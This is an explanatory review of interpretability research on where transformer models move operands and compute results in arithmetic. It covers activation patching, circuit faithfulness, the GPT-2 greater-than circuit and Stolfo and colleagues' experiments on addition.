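# Where transformers move operands and compute results when they do arithmetic

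## What has to happen inside a transformer before it can answer a sum?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers, punctuation marks) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If a model receives "226 - 68 =" and gives "158" the highest probability, it has subtracted in a single pass through its layers, without writing down any intermediate steps. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) calls this "mental math".

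Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out the procedure it has learned. Short sums suit this work because researchers can change one number and know exactly what the answer should become. The work needs full access to a model, so it mostly covers open models of modest size, from GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019), with 12 layers, to Llama-3-70B (Meta, 2024), with 80. It doesn't directly show how a frontier system of 2026 does a sum, especially one that writes out its reasoning first.

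### From four tokens to one answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, use "226 - 68 =" as their running example, mostly with Llama-3-8B, a model with 32 layers. Its tokenizer represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so the prompt is four tokens ("226", "-", "68" and "="). GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older open models that recur in this literature, have single tokens only for numbers up to about 520, so experimenters choose sums that stay within that limit. Most inputs also begin with a start-of-text marker. It holds no number, but Mamidanna and colleagues found that performance collapses when the other tokens can't attend to it, so they allow attention to the marker even when they block attention between the other tokens.

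At each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer adds to it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Apart from some rescaling, the stream changes only by addition. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the equation to show that the final vector at a position is its embedding plus the sum of everything the components have added there. An experimenter can therefore remove one component's contribution, or swap it for another, without changing the other terms of that layer's sum.

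Attention layers and MLPs have access to different information. An attention layer consists of several heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small). Each head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, then copies a transformed version of their contents into the current position. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) separates these two steps, with one pair of matrices determining which positions the head reads from and another pair determining what it writes. Heads cannot read from later positions, so at "68" they have access to "226" and the minus sign, but at "226" they have access to nothing that follows.

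An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, takes the vector at one position, passes it through a wide layer of neurons and adds the result to that same position. It cannot read any other position. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) point out in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that, in their task, an MLP at the end of a sentence can use a number from the middle only if something else has first moved that number to the end. In the running example, an MLP at "=" can use 226 and 68 only after attention has added them, or something computed from them, to the stream at "=".

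The exact layer at which a step happens can depend on the order of work inside each layer. In GPT-2, attention writes first and the MLP of the same layer reads the updated vector. The equations in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) show that GPT-J runs the two in parallel on the same incoming vector, so whatever attention fetches in one layer reaches an MLP only in the next. This difference alone can produce a gap of one layer between two models.

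After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "=" by its output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The vectors at "226", "-" and "68" also yield predictions, each for its own next token, but those vectors affect the answer only through the attention heads that read from their positions. The vector at "=" starts with the same token embedding as it would in "21 + 17 =", so attention has to bring in all the information that makes the answer 158 rather than 38.

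### Two places to subtract

The architecture leaves open whether attention carries the operands (the numbers that the operation takes as input) or the finished result to the final token. The model could bring 226, 68 and the minus sign to the final token, "=", and subtract there. It could also subtract at "68", where "226" and the minus sign are already visible, and then move the result, 158, to "=". Mamidanna and colleagues start from the premise that, in theory, every token can compute on everything before it. Stolfo and colleagues likewise allow that new information can arise at any point in the sequence and then move to the end.

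Subtracting at "68" would take no extra computation, because that position passes through all the layers anyway. Work on factual recall also offers a precedent. When a question needs two look-ups, such as finding the birthplace of a given book's author, models settle the first in early layers, carry its result to the final token in the middle layers, and then do the second, according to earlier studies cited by Mamidanna and colleagues. However, at "68" the model cannot yet have seen the equals sign. The text might continue as "226 - 68 + 5 =" or turn out to be a football score, and 158 would then not be the answer needed.

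Subtracting at "=" avoids the guesswork, but the model then has to fetch the operands and calculate within one column of layers, and only the layers after the operands arrive can do the calculation. A model could also split the work, for example by computing at "68" whether the subtraction needs a borrow and doing the rest at the final token.

Most studies since Stolfo et al. report that attention in the middle layers moves the operands to the final token, where later MLPs write the result, perhaps using a bag of heuristics. A separate question is whether this order reflects a general pattern in which layers at a given depth do the same kind of work whatever the task.

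### Activation patching, worked once

The main instrument for telling such layouts apart is activation patching, which replaces a component's output with the output the same component gave on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the routine, and Nikankin and colleagues apply it with "21 + 17 =" as the other prompt. It takes three runs:

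1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and store the output of every head and every MLP at every position.
2. Run it on "226 - 68 =" and note the probabilities of "158" and "38".
3. Run it on "226 - 68 =" again, but overwrite one component's output at one position with the stored one. Everything downstream recomputes. Note the two probabilities again.

Nikankin and colleagues, following Stolfo and colleagues, then combine the two changes into one number:

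effect = ½ × [ (new P(38) − old P(38)) / old P(38) + (old P(158) − new P(158)) / new P(158) ]

The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. They come from no experiment.

| Run on "226 - 68 =" | P("158") | P("38") | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.80 | 0.001 | |
| Patch the MLP of layer 20 at "=" | 0.40 | 0.005 | ½ × (4 + 1) = 2.5 |
| Patch the MLP of layer 5 at "=" | 0.79 | 0.001 | ½ × (0 + 0.013) ≈ 0.006 |

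In this made-up example, the layer 20 MLP matters and the layer 5 MLP hardly does. Repeating the step for every component and averaging over many pairs of prompts shows how much each component matters, by layer and position.

The size of an effect can mislead because it depends heavily on the starting probability. If "38" had started at 0.0001 instead of 0.001 and still ended at 0.005, the first term would be 49 and the effect 25, ten times as large for practically the same outcome. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a related problem with probabilities. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise finds that the choice of measure, and of the way to spoil the prompt, can change the conclusion. For the arithmetic maps, the choice of measure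 seems to affect mostly the size of the effects. Nikankin and colleagues found the same top components when they repeated the measurement with logits, and Stolfo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with log probabilities.

A harder limit is that patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. "226 - 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" differ in both operands, the operator and the answer, so a large effect at some MLP could come from any of these. Both prompts also need a number as the next token, so if a component encodes only that, swapping its output between them changes nothing, however much the model depends on it.

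The direction of the patch also matters. Copying from "21 + 17 =" into "226 - 68 =" breaks a correct answer, which tests whether a component is necessary. Copying the other way and looking for "158" tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If one head delivers 226 and another delivers 68, corrupting either spoils the answer, but restoring only the first in a run of "21 + 17 =" leaves the plus sign and the 17 in place, so the model does not output 158. If two heads both deliver 68, corrupting one has little effect because the other still supplies it. Wang and colleagues found a version of this in GPT-2 small, where certain backup heads take over only after the usual ones have been knocked out.

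Activation patching can prove that a component's output helps cause the difference between a model's responses to two prompts, but not what that output represents or whether the component computed it. A component may still contribute to the response even if patching it has little effect.

### The other instruments

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. If patching a head at "=" changes the answer, the head may have acted on the output directly or through a later MLP. Path patching separates these routes by restricting the change to chosen connections. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned it into a formal language for claims about these routes. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, change what the layer 10 MLP sends to the output while layer 11 still receives the original. Path patching can show that one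 component affects another along a given route, but not what information travels along it. Researchers also learn only about the routes they test, and the number of routes from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Mean ablation, which needs no second prompt, replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. This removes whatever varies among the prompts and keeps whatever is constant. If a head copies the second operand, its average output over many sums still carries roughly the information that a number is present, but not that the number is 68. Wang and colleagues prefer this to setting the output to zero, since zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average. Mean ablation can prove that a task needs the prompt-specific part of an output, but which part is prompt-specific depends on the prompts averaged. Nikankin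 and colleagues average over all four operators, so their ablation removes information about the operator as well as the operands. Mamidanna and colleagues vary only the operands, so the information that a prompt is a subtraction remains.

A linear probe is a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal state without changing it. The experimenter trains it to predict some quantity from that state, then tests it on prompts not used in training. Nikankin and colleagues train a separate probe for each layer and position, with 1,000 possible answers. If a probe could recover 158 from the state at "68", that would be evidence for an early subtraction. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a linear rule can extract, but as Hanna and colleagues point out, the model may never use it. The probe could also, in principle, do the subtraction itself if the state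 held 226 and 68 as precise magnitudes along two directions, because the difference of two numbers is a linear function of them. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the answer is absent, because the state might encode it non-linearly.

The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers, to show which tokens that state would predict. Researchers also apply it to the output of a single head or MLP to see which tokens that component makes more likely. It can show that a state already makes "158" a likely prediction, but it misses information that the model stores in some other format for later layers to use. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) finds neither operand among the top predictions after any MLP at the final token, and takes this as support for the view that only attention moves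 operands there. The inference is reasonable and other evidence agrees with it, but an operand can be present in the vector without being among the top predictions.

### What a faithful circuit proves

Once these instruments have singled out some components, researchers want to know whether they have found enough of them. They call the set a circuit, switch off everything outside it (usually by mean ablation) and measure how much of the model's performance remains. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. Each study defines it in its own way:

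- Wang and colleagues take the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, and ask what percentage of the full model's gap the circuit recovers.
- Mamidanna and colleagues take the prompts that the full model gets right, and count how many of them the reduced model gets right too.
- Nikankin and colleagues divide the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, then rescale so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component ablated scores 0.

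These numbers are not comparable, because a circuit can score 0.96 under the rescaled logit and still give the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the fully ablated model has a ratio of 0.5, and that the circuit gives "158" a logit of 19.6 and "168" a logit of 20. The ratio is then 0.98, the faithfulness is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96, and the circuit answers 168 instead of 158. A measure based on accuracy would count this prompt as a failure.

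Even with the definition fixed, the score depends on how the rest of the model is switched off. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, re-tested Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The original score was 87%. Other defensible choices, such as ablating connections instead of whole components or using another prompt's values instead of averages, produced scores above 100% and below 0%. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, report that accuracy on a copying task differed by up to 85 percentage points between keeping only the circuit's connections and keeping every outgoing connection from its components.

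High faithfulness means that a circuit suffices for most of the behaviour under one particular ablation. To test whether the model needs the circuit, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact; *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls this measure "kill". Neither test shows that the circuit is the only one. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for two circuits that both complete the Mary-and-John sentences but have as little as possible in common. The two they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each got every sentence right on its own, and cutting either one out of the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The same may be true of arithmetic, so it seems safer to read "the arithmetic circuit" of any model as "an arithmetic circuit".

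### How papers count layers

Some papers call a model's first layer 0 and others call it 1. Hanna and colleagues count from 0, so the last of GPT-2 small's 12 MLPs is MLP 11. Mamidanna and colleagues also number layers from 0, though they number tokens from 1. Stolfo and colleagues start at layer 1 in their equations. Nikankin and colleagues call the first MLP of Llama-3-8B "MLP0". They write the range of its later MLPs as "[16, 32]" but mean the 16 layers from 16 to 31, since they count 200 neurons per layer and 3,200 in all.

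This reference counts layers from 0 and converts the numbering of papers that don't. To compare models of different sizes, it uses relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. For example, layer 16 is at a relative depth of 0.50 in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, and 0.57 in GPT-J, which has 28.

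## Where does GPT-2 small compute greater-than?

In a 2023 study, Hanna and colleagues gave sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" to GPT-2 small and looked for the components that make it continue with a number above 32. They traced the 32 from its token to the output. Greater-than is simpler than subtraction because the model has only one number to compare against, and any later year in the century is a right answer.

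The sentences come from a template with 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "pilgrimage" or "dynasty". GPT-2 splits most years into two tokens, here "17" and "32", so it can finish the second year by predicting two digits. Some common years, such as 1700, have a token of their own. The researchers left those out, since GPT-2 never splits 1700 into "17" and "00" in ordinary text.

### Two scores for one behaviour

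Write YY for the last two digits of the start year, and p(y) for the probability of the two-digit continuation y. The study uses two measures:

probability difference = sum of p(y) for y > YY − sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

For example, if GPT-2 put 90% of its probability on 33 to 99, 8% on numbers up to 32, and 2% on other tokens, the probability difference would be 82%. The actual average over 10,000 sentences was 81.7%, and the single most likely continuation was always a valid year. But a model that ignored the start year and always answered "99" would score 100%, so the second measure checks whether the probabilities jump at each sentence's start year. GPT-2 small averaged 6.0% on this measure. Its probabilities also fall again 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because the wars and dynasties in its training text seldom lasted longer.

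For the patched prompts, the researchers replaced YY with 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that favours years above 32 will now favour years above 01. Since 02 to 32 are all wrong answers to the original sentence, the model's errors should be towards years that are too early. Nothing else in the sentence changes, so the test picks out only components that depend on the start year. The test must be weak for early start years, since replacing 02 with 01 makes only one extra year valid.

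### Backwards from the output

The search used path patching and started at the output. The researchers first patched the direct connection from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the logits at the last token, one at a time. They then asked what feeds the components that mattered, starting with the latest layer. (Head 9.1 below means head 1 of layer 9.)

1. The largest direct contributions to the logits came from MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11, along with head 9.1.
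2. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLPs before it.
3. MLP 10 depended mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. Here the researchers patched both of its routes, the one straight to the logits and the one through MLP 11.
4. MLP 9 depended on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
5. MLP 8 depended on six heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

The resulting circuit has seven attention heads, in layers 5 to 9 of 12, and four MLPs, in layers 8 to 11. To test it, Hanna and colleagues used the prompt with the true start year for the circuit's connections and the 01 prompt for all others. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the full model's score (the rounded figures give 89.0%). Cutoff sharpness rose to 8%.

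The reverse test, with the 01 prompt inside the circuit and the true prompt everywhere else, gave a score of −36.6%, meaning that more probability fell on invalid years than on valid ones. A model that compared against 01 would score below zero, because it would favour the first couple of decades of the century, and most of the start years are later. So the circuit seems to determine which year the model compares against.

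An appendix extends the circuit back to the input. At the YY token, MLPs 0 to 3 and three layer 0 heads prepare the information that later heads copy. This longer circuit keeps 98.3% of the shorter one's score. The appendix also shows that the later heads attend less to the YY token when it is 01, so the 01 patch changes both how much they attend to that token and what they copy from it.

### What the heads and the MLPs write

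The circuit's heads attend from the last token to YY, the last two digits of the start year. Applying the logit lens to their output shows a spike at YY itself. For 1732, "32" scores higher than any other token in the vocabulary. That would be a wrong answer, so the heads appear to move the operand without comparing it to anything.

The MLPs write something else. The table combines results from the logit lens with those from a test in which the researchers separately patched each MLP's direct and indirect routes to the logits.

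| MLP | Drop in performance, direct route | Drop, indirect routes | What its output shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | A mark at the start year, no preference for later years |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Years after the start year go up |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | Years after the start year go up |
| 11 | Its only route | None | Roughly the first 50 years after the start year go up |

MLP 8 mostly provides input to the MLPs above it. MLPs 9 and 10 output the result of the comparison, and MLP 11 adds something like a maximum duration. The researchers first used the logit lens, which skips the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before its output matrix, so they repeated the analysis by patching direct effects and found the same patterns.

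The logit lens readings are stronger evidence for this division of labour than the patching scores, which fall whether a component carries the start year or computes with it. But the logit lens cannot rule out that MLPs 0 to 3 have already done some of the computation at the YY token.

### Inside MLP 10

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and the researchers could patch most of them with almost no effect. A neuron's direct contribution to an end year y is a product:

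contribution to y = activation for this start year × fixed output weight for y

The start year can only scale or flip a neuron's pattern across end years, so no single neuron can compute greater-than. A neuron that favours 50 to 99 may do so strongly when the start year is 1748 and not at all when it is 1712, but the start year can't move the boundary from 50 to 13. One of the ten most important neurons favours later years whatever the start year. Another contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50, and a third lowers the score of every end year when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century. The sum of the ten gives a rough greater-than, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper one.

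How the neurons read the start year is less clear. When Hanna and colleagues projected the input of MLP 8 onto its two main directions of variation, the start years lay in order along a curve. The output of head 7.10 showed the same order, while that of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit, did not. This ordering explains at most part of the behaviour, because removing those directions hardly changed performance. A more thorough method, LEACE, erases whatever a linear rule could extract about the start year from the heads' output. It reduced the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The MLPs may read the year from a non-linear code, or from components that the erasure left unchanged.

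### Where the circuit carries over

The researchers then tried related prompts, again with YY as the number to beat.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small favours | Role of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Later years, correctly | Keeps 98.8% of performance |
| A price that ranges from 17YY dollars to 17 | Higher prices, correctly | Keeps 88.9% |
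| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Higher numbers, correctly | Keeps 67.8%, or 90.3% with MLP 7 and two more heads |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrongly | Keeps over 90% of this wrong behaviour |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Higher numbers, wrongly | Keeps over 90% of this wrong behaviour |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY itself, wrongly | Other heads and MLPs do the work |

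The circuit works on more than one sentence template, but it does not implement a general concept of "greater than". The model doesn't use it on "17YY is smaller than 17", where it would help, but does use it on dates BC, where it makes the answer worse. Hanna and colleagues place the circuit between memorisation and generalisation. The MLPs could store which years come after each start year, and the heads would then supply the start year to look up.

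### How far it compares with a sum

The greater-than task has only one operand, while "226 - 68 =" has two. The circuit therefore shows how a number moves to the last token, but not how two numbers are brought together there. The task's output is also a range of years, so one can't look for the layer where a single result, such as 158 in the subtraction, first appears.

Routing and computing also overlap in depth, so no layer of GPT-2 small separates the two. Attention heads deliver the start year in layers 5 to 9, and the MLPs that use it to compute begin at layer 8. Head 9.1 is still bringing in the year after MLP 8 has acted on it.

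### Do automated searches find the same parts?

Greater-than has since become a standard benchmark for programs that look for circuits automatically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the output and deletes every connection whose removal changes a chosen score by less than a threshold. In one run it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, including a path from MLP 0 through middle-layer heads to the late MLPs. All 68 are among the 262 connections in Conmy and colleagues' coded version of the circuit found by hand.

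That run used the probability difference and one threshold. Conmy and colleagues also measured how well ACDC separates the hand-found connections from the rest across many thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.853 when it was set to preserve the model's whole output distribution, but only 0.461 with the probability difference. They also warn that the hand-made circuit may include superfluous connections and lack important ones, so a mismatch may not be an error by ACDC.

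Other searches find the same main route but different heads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaces MLPs with sparser approximations that are easier to interpret, and finds that features for two-digit numbers in MLP 0 drive MLP 10 through head 9.1. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) finds 29 heads instead of seven, with nearly the same probability difference as the full model. Some of the extra heads are in later layers, and the paper suggests that its method may be crediting them with the work of MLPs, which it did not examine. The manually identified heads used as a benchmark also vary between papers. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) includes head 6.1 among them, which Hanna and colleagues needed only for the list of rising numbers.

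Work from 2025 and 2026 more often reports how small and faithful a circuit is than whether it matches the originally published one. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, note that most programs keep or delete a connection at every token at once. When they treated each position separately, they got similar faithfulness on this task with orders of magnitude fewer connections. *EAP-GP* (2025) reports over 99% faithfulness after removing about 97% of the connections. In Khadka's comparison in *MechRL* (2026), ACDC needed 84 connections, a gradient-based method 100 and a trained search policy 464, all with faithfulness above 0.9. These figures suggest that the behaviour is concentrated in a small part of the network, though not necessarily the same part each time. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, scored their method against the published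 heads and found that it recovered them less well than ACDC did. They suspect that this task is harder for their method because it has no single right answer.

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), the most recent re-test, finds that head 9.1 and MLPs 9 and 10 make the largest direct contributions in GPT-2 small, in line with the original study. It also examines DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, which keeps 87.7% of its teacher's performance on the task. In DistilGPT-2, head 4.1 and MLPs 4 and 5 make the largest contributions, and head 4.1 attends to the prompt in nearly the same way as head 9.1 (mean correlation 0.945).

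Faumi and Sumanathilaka call head 9.1 a "comparison head" and conclude that the student has moved the comparison into layer 4. But a matching attention pattern shows only that both heads attend to the start year, which in the original account is the step that delivers the year. The heads may also be similar because DistilGPT-2 began its training with copies of every other GPT-2 layer. Their list of circuit heads also differs from the original, since it includes head 1.5 and places comparison heads in layers 9 to 11. They acknowledge that they have not tested the full causal chain in the smaller model.

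## How was moving the operands told apart from computing the result?

Addition problems have a single right answer, unlike those in the greater-than task, and many pairs of numbers have the same sum. Stolfo and colleagues (2023) used such pairs to tell components that carry the operands from those that carry the answer.

The researchers worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and repeated the main experiments on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. The prompts came from six templates for each of the four basic operators, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and "11 + 7 =". Two solved examples of the same operation preceded each question, and operands and results were normally whole numbers from 1 to 300. For GPT-J, they drew 50 pairs of prompts per template and operator, or 1,200 pairs. GPT-J answered 67.8% of the questions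 correctly, but only 40.8% of the division questions. The measurements seem to include prompts it got wrong, since the researchers also counted patches that turned a wrong answer into a right one.

### Patching every layer at every token

For each pair, Stolfo and colleagues patched one MLP or one whole attention layer at a time, at a single token, from the first prompt into the second. Write r for the answer to the first prompt and r′ for the answer to the second, P for a probability before the patch and P* for the same probability after it. Their measure, the indirect effect, is the general form of the one used earlier for "226 - 68 =":

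IE = ½ × [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

In GPT-J the first layer's MLP had a large effect at the two operand tokens. That was to be expected, because those are the tokens that differ between the prompts. At the final token, two groups of layers stood out: attention in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs around layer 20. (If the study's plots count from 1, as its equations do, these numbers are one too high.)

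The same two groups stood out when the researchers kept the operands but changed the operator, for example from the sum of 11 and 7 to their product. The MLP effect peaked at layers 19 and 20 for all four operators.

This map is what we would expect if attention moves the operands and the MLPs compute with them. But the operands and the answer changed together, so an MLP at layer 20 could be either moving the operands or computing the result.

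### Two sums with one answer

The central control changes the operands but keeps the answer fixed. For example, Stolfo and colleagues pair "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" with "What is the sum of 14 and 18?", which both come to 32. A component that writes "32" should give much the same output on both prompts, so swapping that output between them should have no effect. Swapping should still disturb the answer if the component carries operands, because its output differs between the prompts.

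This example uses invented probabilities. The model is given 14 + 18, and the patch comes from either 25 + 9, which equals 34, or 25 + 7, which equals 32, the same as 14 + 18.

| Patched component | Patch from 25 + 9 | IE | Patch from 25 + 7 | IE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the result | P(34) rises from 0.01 to 0.04, P(32) falls from 0.60 to 0.30 | ½ × (3 + 1) = 2 | P(32) stays at 0.60 | 0 |
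| Carries some operand information | The same changes | 2 | P(32) falls from 0.60 to 0.30 | ½ × (−0.5 + 1) = 0.25 |

The operand carrier's score also drops, from 2 to 0.25, although the patch halves P(32) both times. When both prompts have the same answer, r and r′ are the same number and the formula reduces to ½ × (x + 1/x − 2), where x is P\*(r) / P(r). The score no longer includes the rise in probability of an answer that started out very unlikely, which made up most of the score in the first condition. So the raw scores from the two conditions aren't on the same scale, and a component "keeps its effect" only in that it still stands out among the others. The log-probability measure, which led the researchers to the same conclusions, is less sensitive to this. It would give the operand carrier 2.08 in the first condition and 0.69 in the second.

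The test also depends on the patch replacing only some of the operand information. If a single component delivered both operands, replacing 14 and 18 with 25 and 7 would still give 32, and the component would look as if it carried the result. In GPT-J several attention layers have an effect, so patching one of them probably leaves a mixture of old and new operands, which makes the sum wrong.

In the real experiment, attention's profile across layers was nearly the same whether or not the answer changed, with the largest contribution at layer 13. When the answer stayed the same, the late MLPs lost most of their effect, and the peak MLP effect moved from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14 to 18. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 therefore seem to hold information that depends on which operands the model received, while those in layers 19 and 20 seem to hold information that depends mainly on the total.

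Stolfo and colleagues also patched between prompts with the same correct answer and checked which patches changed the model's top answer. Patches at layers 19 and 20 were more likely than those at layers 14 to 17 to correct a wrong answer, and less likely to make a right answer wrong. Suppose GPT-J gets 25 + 7 right and 14 + 18 wrong. Patching in a component that carries "32" can correct the second sum, but patching in one that carries 25 and 7 gives it the wrong operands. This check is arguably stronger evidence than the peaks, since it doesn't rely on the scale of the indirect effect.

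### The late MLPs' share

To compare models, Stolfo and colleagues computed the share of the total MLP effect that comes from MLPs at the final token in the second half of the layers:

share = sum of log(IE + 1) over the late final-token MLPs / sum of log(IE + 1) over all MLPs

The accuracies in the table show how well each model did on the task.

| Model | Accuracy | Share, answer changes | Share, answer fixed |
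|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | 81.3% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |

In GPT-J, the late MLPs' total falls from about two-thirds of the total for all other MLPs to about a twentieth. Part of that drop may come from the formula, which shrinks small effects more than large ones when the answer is fixed. But the drop is large in every row, and it also appears when the prompts use "seven" instead of "7". The LLaMA and Goat figures cover only questions with one-digit answers, because LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into digits.

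### Is the late site specific to arithmetic?

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the late MLPs are just where GPT-J prepares to output any number, using questions that need a number but no calculation, such as "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" GPT-J got 86.7% of them right. MLPs in layers 14 to 20 at the final token again had some effect, but the late share was only 8.7%, compared with 40.2% for arithmetic. On factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, the late share was 4.2%, and the main effect was in early layers at the subject tokens.

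They then looked inside the layer 19 MLP, which had the largest late effect on all these tasks. They ranked its 4,096 output dimensions ("neurons") by indirect effect and compared the top 400 across tasks. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50% of them. Arithmetic and number retrieval shared 22% or 23%, depending on how the arithmetic prompts wrote their numbers. Arithmetic and factual recall shared 9% to 10%, about the same as the 9.8% that two random rankings would share. The late MLPs therefore do more than format a number for output, although the overlaps measure only which dimensions rank highly, not how strong their effects are.

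A different kind of check used questions with three operands, of which Pythia 2.8B initially answered only 0.9% correctly. Apart from the early layers at the operand tokens, only the last layer's MLP had a notable effect. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 sets of operands for each of 29 templates, accuracy rose to 39.7%, the middle-to-late MLP site appeared at the final token, and the late share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

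A model that can't work out an answer can't have a component that carries it, so some new site had to appear. The experiment shows that this site is in the same place as the one for two operands. The fixed-answer control gave a less clear result here, since the share fell only to 13.6%, possibly because two questions with the same final answer can still have different intermediate results. For example, an MLP that carried the quotient in "the difference between 20 and the ratio between 12 and 3" would keep its effect even if the final answer stayed at 16.

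### What a whole attention layer can hide

In the fixed-answer test, attention kept its effect while the MLPs at layers 19 and 20 lost theirs, so attention doesn't carry only a result finished at an earlier token. But it could still carry both operands and a result. Each attention layer in GPT-J adds the outputs of 16 heads, and if one head moved a result while the others moved operands, the layer would keep its effect. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds some GPT-J heads that output the sum and others that output the operands. Stolfo and colleagues list treating attention as a single block among the limitations of their study.

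They also changed both operands at once, so their map can't show whether a layer brings in the first number, the second or both. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, changed one operand at a time. In Llama-3-8B, they started their search for result-producing MLPs at layer 15 when they varied the second operand and at layer 16 when they varied the first, because they took the operand's information to have arrived by those layers.

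An MLP could pass this test as a result carrier without writing the full result. One that wrote only "the answer ends in 2" or "the answer is about 30" would give the same output for 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The test also doesn't show that the MLPs at layers 19 and 20 did the calculation, since they could be amplifying something that earlier MLPs had computed.

Patching one layer at a time may also understate the effect of layers that work together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* suggests patching several adjacent layers at once when single layers show only small effects, though it warns that this can inflate the results. Attention normally has an effect from layer 11 to layer 18, but the model may not need attention in all of those layers. Mamidanna and colleagues later found that a much shorter window can be enough.

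### From layers to single heads

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, studied individual attention heads, mainly in LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They used path patching to measure how each head affects the logit of the correct answer, either directly or through later MLPs, while holding all other heads at their normal outputs. The replacement activations came from a second prompt that kept the numbers but removed the operation, so "42 plus 34 is equal to" became "42 nothing 34 is equal to".

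Fewer than 5% of the 1,024 heads mattered much, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. But only five of the ten most important heads the study lists are in those layers, while one is in layer 11 and four are in layers 18 to 30. Head 12.22 had the largest effect, lowering the correct logit by 14.0%. The MLPs up to layer 16 had almost no effect on the logit, and later ones changed it by about 10%.

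Zhang and colleagues then looked at what the important heads attend to from the final token. Heads 12.22 and 13.11 attend mostly to the operands, and heads 11.8 and 14.2 mostly to the operator, whether it appears as "+" or "plus". These heads attend little to the other tokens. The pattern also held for sentences the researchers hadn't used in the search.

Both prompts used in the patching contain 42 and 34, so patching a head that copied these numbers the same way in both would have had no effect. Patching the operand heads did have an effect, so they must also respond to the operation, for instance by attending less to the numbers when there is nothing to add. The evidence that they move operands comes from their attention patterns and from a separate test with mean ablation, which removes the particular numbers.

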